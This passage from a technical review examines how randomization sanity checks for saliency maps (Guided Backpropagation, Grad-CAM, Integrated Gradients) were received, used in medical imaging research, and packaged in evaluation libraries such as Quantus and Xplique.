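Sixt and colleagues then ran the weight test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard classifier. The methods that failed included Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that redistribute the class score backward layer by layer. Sixt and colleagues also compared the maps for the correct class and a random class, using 200 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that failed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for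 the others. DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference input, was the only modified method to pass. It allows positive and negative contributions to influence each other, and when the team removed this feature, it had the same problem as the rest.

Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code for the 2018 experiments. The bug had kept the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged even when the randomization reached the early layers. With a correct implementation, the maps from Guided Backpropagation still did not depend on the later layers.

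Researchers had already used some of these methods in applied work, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues thought the failure might matter less there, because local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. They suggested that standard image datasets had helped to hide the problem, because most of their photographs show only one class of object. If a photograph shows a cat and no dog, nobody notices that the map for "dog" would look the same as the map for "cat".

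Some researchers still see uses for these methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that they are insensitive to the weights, but interprets their maps as the input information a network uses rather than as scores for each input. It also notes that they have helped people detect spurious correlations. On this interpretation, a map might help show what information gets through the network, but it would still not measure how much each pixel counted towards a class. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld found that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed their modified tests, so they saw no reason to prefer one to the other on the basis of such tests.

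### What the libraries tell their users

Captum, a library for explaining neural networks built in PyTorch, includes both methods that failed the randomization tests in 2018. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* explains how they work and presents Guided Grad-CAM as a way to combine fine detail with sensitivity to the class, but doesn't mention the tests. It links to Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 paper, which found that similar maps barely depend on the chosen neuron, but only as further reading on the older deconvolution method.

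Captum's source code contains two programming warnings related to Guided Backpropagation, and neither mentions that the method failed randomization tests. The first, which also appears in Captum's *Guided GradCAM* documentation, is that the method won't work properly unless the network's ReLUs are written as modules. The second, shown when the program runs, is that Captum is temporarily changing how the ReLUs pass gradients backward. Xplique, a library that works with TensorFlow, doesn't mention the failure on its *Guided Backpropagation* page either. The page introduces the method as one of the first of its kind and likens it to a filter on backpropagation.

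A library can include a method without recommending it. Researchers need working implementations of weak methods to test them, and Sixt and colleagues relied on two existing packages for their experiments. But someone who learns about Guided Backpropagation only from these pages could easily produce a sharp, convincing map without finding out what is wrong with the method.

### Grad-CAM's lead in medical imaging

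*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published from 2022 to 2026. Some studies used several methods, which gave 76 uses in total. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of these, or 47%. Attention maps, which display weights from inside certain networks, came next with 9. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, was third with 6. Two of the listed studies used Integrated Gradients, and none named Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM.

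Research on diagnosing oral cancer from photographs shows a similar pattern. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) found 127 studies, of which 47 used at least one explanation method. Grad-CAM appeared in 31 of the 47, and attention maps were again second, with 5.

The list compiled by Al-Hammad and colleagues gives a year for each study, so it is possible to see whether Grad-CAM's share has been growing:

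| Year | Dental imaging studies | Studies using Grad-CAM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 2026 | 16 | 12 | 75% |

The numbers show no steady trend, and they are too small to read much into the jump in 2026, which covers only part of the year. More importantly, all these studies appeared after the 2018 tests. The oral cancer review goes back to 2015, but Goodmaker and colleagues reported the explanation methods only as totals for the whole period, so neither review can show whether researchers switched to Grad-CAM after 2018. Guided Backpropagation may be absent from the dental studies because people abandoned it, or because dental researchers never used it much.

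Grad-CAM had other advantages. It was already two years old when the tests came out. Unlike its predecessor, CAM, it needs neither a particular pooling layer nor retraining. It is designed for convolutional networks, which 115 of the 127 oral cancer studies used. It is also fast, and its output is a soft patch of color that a clinician can compare with the location of a lesion. These features would probably have made it popular even without the randomization tests.

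The tests also seem to have had little influence on how dental researchers evaluated their maps. Al-Hammad and colleagues found that 56 of the 61 studies checked, mostly by eye, whether the highlighted area was in a plausible place, but none tested whether the map was faithful to the model.

### Why Integrated Gradients survived a mixed result

Integrated Gradients got a mixed result in 2018. After randomization, its maps still looked like the original image, but the signed scores changed completely. This hurt the method's standing less than it might have, because the argument for it had always rested more on axioms than on how its maps looked. Captum's documentation still calls two of these axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, the cornerstones of the approach.

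The axioms and the randomization tests concern different properties. Completeness, for example, specifies what the scores must add up to. It holds for a random network as well as a trained one, so a map can satisfy it exactly and still look much the same after randomization. A poor result in the visual comparison also doesn't show that the axiom is false.

A more persistent dispute concerns the baseline. Many users choose an image of all zeros, which is often black. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so if a network recognizes a black dog by its body, most of the body will be missing from the map. A white baseline causes the same problem for white objects. In tabular data, zero may have its own meaning, such as no income, so it can't simply stand for missing information.

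An all-zero baseline can also remove the advantage of integrating. In some ReLU networks without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is then constant along the line from zero to the image, so its average equals the gradient at the image. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same result as gradient times input, as Wang and colleagues note in their review, citing Hesse and colleagues.

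Researchers have tried blurred images, random pixels, and the image farthest from the input as alternative baselines. Expected Gradients instead averages the result over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$:

$$E_{\text{EG}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[E_{\text{IG}}(x, x')\big]$$

A black pixel can now receive credit whenever the sampled baseline has a different value there. The user still has to choose the distribution from which baselines are sampled, and Wang and colleagues conclude that every baseline has advantages and disadvantages.

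These problems led researchers to modify Integrated Gradients rather than drop it. Wang and colleagues describe ten later methods that change its baseline, its path or the way it combines gradients. They present noise in the maps as the main motivation for these methods, and do not describe any of them as a response to the randomization tests.

Evidence on how well Integrated Gradients works is also mixed. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged several images in a grid and gave each one a separate classifier that the other images could not influence, so any score outside the relevant image had to be wrong. Integrated Gradients performed well on this test after smoothing. But Sixt and colleagues cited a 2018 experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Integrated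 Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly, and both were worse than a random ranking.

### Evidence that the tests changed choices

The strongest evidence of influence would be researchers giving the randomization tests as their reason for choosing or dropping a method. Neither of the 2026 reviews reports a study in which they did. Al-Hammad and colleagues cite the 2018 paper when they call for better evaluation, including checks of sensitivity to a model's parameters, but that citation doesn't show why the earlier researchers chose Grad-CAM.

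At least one later paper used a method that had failed the randomization tests. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) used a variant of Guided Backpropagation to explain a network that works out which way up a photograph should be. The stated reason, that its maps are clearer than gradient maps, is much the same as the one Springenberg and colleagues gave in 2014.

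The influence on people who study attribution methods is easier to document. According to its acknowledgments, *When Explanations Lie* began when an anonymous reviewer of an earlier paper encouraged Sixt and colleagues to report results on the sanity checks.

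## From convincing pictures to tests against the model, 2019 to 2022

The 2018 tests had a clearer effect on people who study explanation methods than on people who use them. Before the tests, the inventors of a method could argue for it mostly with pictures. Within a few years, critics wanted evidence that a map depends on the model, and some also wanted to know whether it helps anyone find a fault.

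Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, described this history in three stages. First, inventors present a method in a simple setting. Then other researchers test it more thoroughly and question its reliability, as happened with saliency maps in 2018. Finally, new evaluations multiply and contradict each other, so nobody can say which method suits which task. Selvaraju and colleagues had measured Grad-CAM's performance in several ways, so Chaszczewicz goes too far in writing that nobody had evaluated the early saliency methods quantitatively. But none of those measurements compared a trained network with an untrained one.

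### Intuitions that nobody had checked

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) drew a general lesson from results like those of 2018. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argued that people who try to interpret neural networks rely too much on unverified intuition. Their opening example is a bell curve, which has most of its mass near its center. In a thousand dimensions, nearly all of the mass lies in a thin shell some distance from the center, though it is natural to assume that it stays near the center. Neural networks also have very many dimensions, so intuitions from simple cases need checking there too. They thought that researchers too often assumed that a method reflects the model and that the examples in a figure are typical.

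Leavitt and Morcos took saliency maps as their first case study. They wrote that the methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear", because edge-like maps look right to people whether or not they reflect the model. They also cited one experiment in which saliency maps did not help participants predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only a little.

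They overstated the failures found in 2018, writing that many methods produced nearly identical maps after all the weights had changed. Only Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had clearly failed the weight test.

The other case study concerned single neurons. Researchers had found a neuron in a language model that responded to sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest switched it off in 2019, and the model still detected sentiment almost as well as before, so the neuron's response did not show that the model relied on it. Other experiments concerned class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies between classes. Morcos and others had found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did not generalize better, and sometimes generalized worse.

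Switching off neurons in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that these worked about as well as ordinary networks or better. They also cited contrary evidence from a study of language models, in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

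As a remedy, Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to state hypotheses that could turn out to be false, and showed how to improve a bad one. They started with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, which is untestable because "foundation" could mean almost anything. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since some might exist by chance. A better hypothesis is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If so, silencing a combination should do more damage.

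The weight randomization test fits this pattern well because its result can be evidence that a map mainly reflects the photograph rather than what the network has learned.

Leavitt and Morcos also advised researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture feels, to show a baseline beside it, to measure instead of only looking, and to run experiments with people. They cited the 2018 paper as an example of good measurement, and thought its main conclusions followed from just randomization and Spearman's rank correlation. Measurement was harder than this suggests, because the absolute and signed versions of that correlation had given opposite results for Integrated Gradients, and someone still had to decide which version mattered.

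That decision depends on what the map is for. In a workshop version of their paper, Morcos and Leavitt made a similar point about implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks with identical outputs should get identical maps. A researcher who cares about the intermediate layers may want to tell such networks apart, so the axiom isn't always desirable.

### Finding a known fault

The weight test is a weak test of whether a saliency method helps with debugging, because randomizing the weights wrecks the network. An engineer usually has a network that mostly works and wants to know whether it has a less obvious fault.

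Been Kim, a co-author of the 2018 paper, discussed both problems in slides for a talk called *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*. One objection to the 2018 tests was that a map might show features the network could have used, even if the map doesn't change with the prediction. Kim answered with images of four organs whose maps all highlight the same dotty texture. The texture seems to explain the diagnoses if the network finds cancer in all four organs, but the maps can't explain why it would find cancer in only two. Kim then asked which practical tasks saliency maps could still help with.

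*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) studied this by deliberately introducing faults into the training data, the model's weights or the images the model received after training. The 2018 tests fall into the first two categories.

For one of the data faults, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned to use the background. The team compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps. The strict reference put all the relevance on the background. The relaxed reference did the same, but weighted the background by the method's own map of the scene without the animal. Structural similarity (SSIM) with the relaxed reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and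 the team concluded that the maps can reveal this fault.

The evidence is weaker than those scores suggest. No method scored above 0.70 against the strict reference, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The relaxed reference comes from the method under test, so a method that copies edges from the scene could match it fairly well even if the network ignored the background. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 against the relaxed reference, almost the same as the plain gradient at 0.83.

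Saliency maps did not help find labeling errors. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the map for a mislabeled image with the map from a network trained on the same image with its correct label. The maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. They could still be faithful, since both networks may have relied on the same parts of the bird.

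The team also repeated the cascading randomization on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation and several other methods that modify the backward pass were again insensitive to the higher layers, in line with the findings of Sixt and colleagues.

The last fault was giving a network images of a kind it had not been trained on. The researchers took small pictures of clothing and compared the maps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. For the plain gradient, the SSIM was between 0.57 and 0.70, so the maps looked moderately alike, but the rank correlations were within 0.003 of zero. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that some came from networks trained for a different task.

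Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw images, predictions and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients maps. Participants rejected models with wrong labels or a randomized top layer, but mainly because of the wrong predictions rather than the maps.

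The model that relied on backgrounds was the exception. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but individual ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the model. The maps gave people a reason to doubt the model, but often not enough to make them reject it. The researchers noted that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know less about than dog breeds.

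### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

The experimenters in the bird and dog study knew that the background was the problem, but engineers often don't have that kind of information. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. The tag is a spurious signal, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the disease.

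The team used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as hands of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class predicted for an image $x$, let $x_c$ be the same image with signal $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that had the signal in training. The score is

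$$P\big(f(x_c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

This score is the probability that adding the signal switches the prediction to class $j$. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared maps from spurious and normal networks. These are the average SSIM scores for the hand X-rays with the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
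|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, spurious network: similarity to a map of the tag alone (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged image: similarity between spurious and normal networks (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tagged image: similarity between spurious and normal networks (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tagged image, normal network: similarity to a map of the tag alone (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

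Guided Backpropagation did best in the first row, which surprised the researchers. Someone who tested it only on a network known to rely on the tag would have chosen it over the other three. But it did worst in the other rows, highlighting the tag even for a network that ignored it. This makes sense for a method that partly reproduces the input image. As in 2018, researchers could see the problem only by comparing results from two networks.

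The other methods had a milder version of the same problem. The plain gradient had passed the weight test, yet its maps for a normal network had an SSIM of 0.56 with a map of the tag alone. A method's maps can therefore change when all the trained weights are randomized and still wrongly suggest that the network relies on a particular feature.

The second row simulates the situation of the engineer, who has no images containing the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not warn the engineer. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two networks. But networks can differ for many harmless reasons, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with. The background blur was a harder case, difficult to detect with any of the four methods even when the researchers knew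 that it was there.

The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants knew there might be spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, explanations from influence functions or TCAV, or only the predictions. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction, and TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

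Participants who did not get the warning gave spurious models a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among those who got the warning, only the TCAV group rejected them, with a median rating of 2. But TCAV works only if the user already suspects the right concept, and it could not detect the blur. Adebayo and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, on images that contain the signal. Kim had been similarly cautious while the study was under review, answering "Not many" when asked what kinds of spurious correlation researchers could hope to catch.

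In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to how the study measured similarity. They compared an artificial method that produced ideal maps with one that produced pure noise. In the comparison of untagged images, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished them.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human observer with a classifier. For each of three spurious signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a saliency map which group a network belonged to. On a dataset of simple shapes, it was right between 72% and 83% of the time for networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the maps contain a lot of information about hidden faults, but often in a form that people can't see.

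This is good evidence that the maps contain some information, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier had been trained on 70 faulty networks with the same signal it later had to detect. Its accuracy also fell to between 59% and 69% on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class.

### What authors did in practice

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on whether authors had changed their habits. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing forms of "explain" or "interpret", and found 361 relevant papers, 312 of which introduced a new explanation method.

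Of those 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%, and some papers included both. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Two earlier reviews had found evaluations in only 5% and 21% of papers, but they covered different literature and counted differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

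Nauta and colleagues also listed which of the 361 papers used each automated evaluation. Five used weight randomization and three used label randomization, while 31 used incremental deletion, the kind of test that Samek and colleagues had developed. Another 62 measured agreement with domain knowledge, for example by checking whether a heat map overlaps a hand-drawn box. The 2020 debugging study by Adebayo's own team was in both randomization counts, and a paper by Sixt and colleagues was also among the five that used weight randomization.

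These counts probably miss some uses of the tests. Many papers on saliency or attribution, including the 2018 paper, don't have "explain" or "interpret" in their titles. The reviewers also left out appendices, where authors often put additional checks. The tests don't suit every kind of explanation in the sample, which included decision trees and written explanations. Deletion is a fairer comparison because it also applies mainly to feature scores and heat maps. It had been around for about three years longer, but 31 against 5 is still a large gap.

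The figure for domain knowledge is more informative. Agreement with domain knowledge measures how plausible an explanation is, and Nauta and colleagues warned that it doesn't show whether the explanation is correct. Many authors had replaced a visual impression with a number, but the number still measured whether the map highlighted what people expected.

By 2020, the 2018 paper had changed how researchers argued about explanations more than what they routinely did. Nauta and colleagues cited its comparison with edge detectors as a clear example of why pictures can mislead, and presented their review partly as a response to Leavitt and Morcos. They classed the weight test as a necessary but not sufficient check of correctness, and advised running it several times in case two maps are similar by chance. The tests had been available for only two years by then, however, which is a short time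 for a new method to catch on, and the review ends before evaluation software made them easier to run.

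## Randomization tests in evaluation software, 2021 to 2026

In the first years after 2018, anyone who wanted to run the weight randomization test had to program it or adapt the code that Adebayo and colleagues had published. Developers of explanation software then began to build the test into their packages. Users can now run it with a few lines of Python, but some packaged versions report far less than the original experiment did.

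### A visual check for medical images

*TorchEsegeta* (Chatterjee, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents a package for explaining networks that analyze medical images, including three-dimensional scans. Most attribution methods explain a single class score, but many medical networks segment images, labeling every pixel. TorchEsegeta therefore adds up the pixel scores for each class, which gives the attribution method one number to explain.

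The package includes cascading randomization as a visual check. The user looks at the map after each stage and judges whether it gets worse. If it doesn't, Chatterjee and colleagues consider the method inaccurate or unsuitable for that model.

They tried this on three versions of U-Net, a common segmentation network, trained to find blood vessels in brain scans. They displayed maps from four methods, all of which faded as the randomization progressed. Guided Grad-CAM had been one of the two clear failures in 2018, but here it appeared to depend most strongly on the weights, because its map disappeared completely after the first stage.

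The networks and the task were different, so the two results don't have to agree. But a map that goes blank is weak evidence that the method passed. If randomization leaves the Grad-CAM grid all zeros, the Guided Grad-CAM map is blank even if its Guided Backpropagation part hasn't changed.

TorchEsegeta also computes two numerical metrics, neither of which involves a randomized network. Infidelity is the error in using the map to predict how the output will respond to a change in the input. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Low values are better for both. Chatterjee and colleagues reported them for Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution and the input gradient, and Guided Backpropagation had the lowest values on both metrics for all three networks. A user who looked only at these metrics would have chosen Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 tests.

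### Quantus and its six categories

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) described *Quantus*, a toolkit devoted to evaluating explanations. They thought too many researchers still judged explanations by eye, and that those who measured them used such different settings and preprocessing that their results were hard to compare and sometimes contradictory. The user supplies a model, some images and an attribution method, and gets a score with a single line of code.

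Hedström and colleagues sorted the metrics into six categories and counted how many of each they found in three other libraries, Captum, AIX360 and TorchRay. Captum and AIX360 are general explanation libraries, and TorchRay contains visualization methods for convolutional networks.

| Category | What the metrics measure | Captum | AIX360 | TorchRay | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with higher scores affect the prediction more | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
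| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the input changes slightly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Localization | Whether the high scores fall in a chosen region, such as a box around the object | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Complexity | Whether the map relies on only a few features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the map satisfies axioms such as completeness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Randomization | How far the map deteriorates when the labels or the model are randomized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

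By this count, none of the other three libraries included a randomization test more than four years after the 2018 tests. The comparison favors Quantus, since the others are mainly for producing explanations rather than evaluating them.

The deletion tests that developed from the work of Samek and colleagues are in the faithfulness category, while the weight test has its own category. This is a reasonable way to organize the code, because the two kinds of test work very differently. But the weight test is also meant to check faithfulness, and someone who runs only the metrics in the faithfulness category will miss it.

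The second test in the randomization category, random logit, compares the map for one class with the map for another class chosen at random. Sixt and colleagues had made the same comparison when they investigated methods that modify the backward pass. The developers later added two variants of the weight test. Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* page, which reproduces the toolkit's own description, lists all four tests and includes a disclaimer that the inventors of the metrics have not verified these implementations, and that a metric may not measure what its inventors claimed.

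### The warning that Quantus prints

Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* runs the weight test on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Before returning the scores, the software prints a warning that the result is likely to depend on the similarity measure and the order in which the layers are randomized, and that normalizing the maps or taking absolute values may destroy or distort information. The warning also includes a request to check the settings and a reference to the 2018 paper.

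This is sound advice, since taking absolute values had changed the result for Integrated Gradients in 2018. But the warning doesn't include recommended settings, and the tutorial gives no reason for the ones it uses. Its example normalizes the maps and randomizes the network from the input upward, the reverse of the original order. The warning also omits the most important limitation, that a method can pass the test without explaining anything.

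Users can switch the warning off. It seems to have been missing from Quantus for a time, and the developers added it back in version 0.5.1, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

The same release notes list other changes that could affect a score. In early versions, users passed all their settings in one list, and the software could ignore a misspelled one, so users could believe they had changed a setting when they hadn't. From version 0.2.0, the software gave an error message instead. Version 0.3.0 changed the default way of normalizing maps, because the old one treated positive and negative scores differently. After that update, a measure such as SSIM, which depends on the actual values as well as their order, could give a different result for the same maps. A paper that reports only that its method did well on the Quantus weight test therefore omits information readers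 need, including the software version.

### One number from Xplique

Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* goes further in condensing the test. The software computes a map for each image with the trained model. It then makes a copy of the model, replaces the weights in the top 25% of its layers with random values, and computes the maps again. For each image it calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps, and it returns the average over all $n$ images:

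$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho\big(E_{f}(x_i),\, E_{\tilde f}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model and $\tilde f$ is the partly randomized copy. Users can randomize a different share of the layers, stop at a particular layer or start from the input instead. According to the documentation, lower scores are better, and a low correlation is desirable for a faithful method.

The differences from the original experiment are considerable:

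| | 2018 experiment | Quantus tutorial | Xplique default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers randomized | All, block by block from the output | All, layer by layer from the input | Top 25%, from the output |
| Comparison of maps | Two rank correlations, SSIM, HOGs and visual inspection | One rank correlation | One rank correlation |
| Result | Maps and measurements along the cascade | One curve per method | One number |

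Randomizing only the top layers is a sensible default in that it should catch Guided Backpropagation, which is insensitive to those layers. But the lower three quarters of the network keep their trained weights, so the score does not measure whether the map depends on them.

The phrase "lower is better" can also mislead, because it suggests that the metric ranks methods by quality. Once a correlation is low, there is no reason to think that an even lower one is better. A method that scores 0 could be producing only noise, while one that scores 0.3 could be a faithful method whose maps overlap because the trained and randomized networks both respond to the same bright object.

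Xplique's metric treats a correlation of −1 as the best possible score, but it means that the randomized model's map ranks the pixels in exactly the reverse order of the original model's map, so the two are as closely related as they can be. If a method had a correlation of 0.8 for half of the images and −0.8 for the other half, its average would be zero. This would look like an excellent result, even though each map from the randomized model would resemble either the original or something like its photographic negative. Adebayo and colleagues could have noticed this by looking at the maps, but Xplique's metric doesn't display them.

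An average can hide large differences between images even when none of the scores are negative. Quantus returns a separate random logit score for each image. In its tutorial, the scores for the input gradient on 20 images range from 0.28 to 0.82, and few are close to the average of 0.52.

Xplique has no documented option for replacing Spearman's correlation with another measure, so users can't easily check whether their conclusion depends on the choice of measure. The random seed defaults to 42, which makes the result reproducible, but rerunning the metric with the same seed won't show how much the score varies between sets of random weights. Nauta and colleagues had recommended repeating the test because of this variation.

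The metric is still useful. A score near 1 is a clear sign that a map hardly depends on the top layers, and a user can find that out in minutes. The documentation rightly treats high scores with caution, as a sign that the method may not be using the model's information faithfully, but it has no similar caution about low scores.

### Why the label test is harder to package

The documented randomization metrics in Quantus and Xplique do not include the label randomization test. Hedström and colleagues mentioned randomized labels when they defined the category in 2023, but neither of the two metrics they counted in it shuffles labels. The later description on Ecosyste.ms gives model parameters as its only example of what is randomized.

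The likely reason is that the label test requires training a second network. Software can quickly randomize a network's weights by overwriting numbers in a copy, but randomizing the labels means shuffling them and training a new network until it has memorized them. A function that receives a trained model and a batch of images lacks the full training set, the training code and a criterion for when to stop training. Adebayo and colleagues had all three, and even they ran the label test only on two datasets of small grayscale images.

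Random logit takes much less computation, since it needs only one trained network and two maps per image. Xplique's *Random Logit Metric* measures the similarity of the two maps with SSIM. The metric's documentation page quotes the passage where Adebayo and colleagues reported that some methods are independent of the training data and the model parameters. A reader could easily mistake the metric for their label test, especially since the page presents it as a check of whether the map is sensitive to the label.

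The label test compares maps for the same class from two networks, one trained on correct labels and one on shuffled labels, while random logit compares maps for two classes from a single network. A method could produce very different maps for "junco" and "tiger cat" whether the network had learned real patterns or had only memorized shuffled labels, so random logit would not reveal whether the maps reflect that difference.

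Its scores are also hard to interpret without a reference point. Two faithful maps may overlap if the classes share evidence, as two bird species would. The input gradient's average of 0.52 in the Quantus tutorial falls within the range that Sixt and colleagues found for methods that passed the weight test, although it sounds mediocre on its own.

### The smooth and efficient variants

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the weight test, partly because Binder and colleagues had found that the original favors noisy maps. The smooth variant adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the resulting maps for each network, and only then compares the two averages. The efficient variant doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase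 after the whole network has been randomized:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network, $\hat e$ is the map for the random one, $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into bin $b$ of a histogram with $B$ bins, and $\xi$ is the histogram's entropy. If 90% of the pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and $q$ is about 3.3. A positive $q$ means the map became more complex, which Hedström and colleagues expected of a faithful method because a random network's output is more uncertain.

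This expectation is open to question because a map can change completely and become simpler. When Guided Grad-CAM's map went blank in the TorchEsegeta experiment, Chatterjee and colleagues saw the strongest dependence on the weights of any method they displayed. But the efficient variant gives a blank map the lowest possible score, $q = -1$, because all its pixels fall in one bin and its entropy is zero.

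Hedström and colleagues acknowledged a problem with the smooth variant. Noise may be a real property of a method, and removing it before the test means evaluating maps that users never see. The variant also averages over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, which makes SmoothGrad harder to distinguish from the plain gradient. The smooth variant takes far more computation than the original test, while the efficient variant takes less because it needs only two maps per image.

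With the smooth variant, the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods on ImageNet classifiers rose sharply, a worse result, while those of Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore exaggerated the differences between methods, but most of the gap remained.

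The efficient variant changed the results more. Hedström and colleagues used it to rank ten attribution methods and a set of random scores, and the order differed greatly from that of the original test. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the input gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. The random scores should always have ranked last, and they generally ranked lower than under the original test. In some settings, though, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly worse than they did.

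Hedström and colleagues concluded that every method they tried passes if the test requires only that its maps change at all when the network is randomized. This requirement is weaker than the one in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues expected the maps to differ substantially. The conclusion is also compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' erratum on Guided Backpropagation. On the two new scales, all the methods had similarly poor scores, so the variants give a user little basis for choosing a method.

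### Evaluating the metrics

If two versions of a test rank the same methods in different orders, a user needs a way to decide which version to trust. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize digits pasted onto photographs, then compared the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM using different measures of faithfulness. The input gradient ranked first or last depending on the measure.

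Such disagreements can also arise within a single metric. A deletion test, for example, needs a rule for filling in the removed pixels, and Hedström and colleagues had shown in their Quantus paper that the choice of rule can affect the ranking of methods. A researcher who wants a new method to look good could try several rules and report the most favorable result. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström found that apparently harmless changes to a metric's settings can change the outcome considerably, and proposed ranking methods across many settings rather than one.

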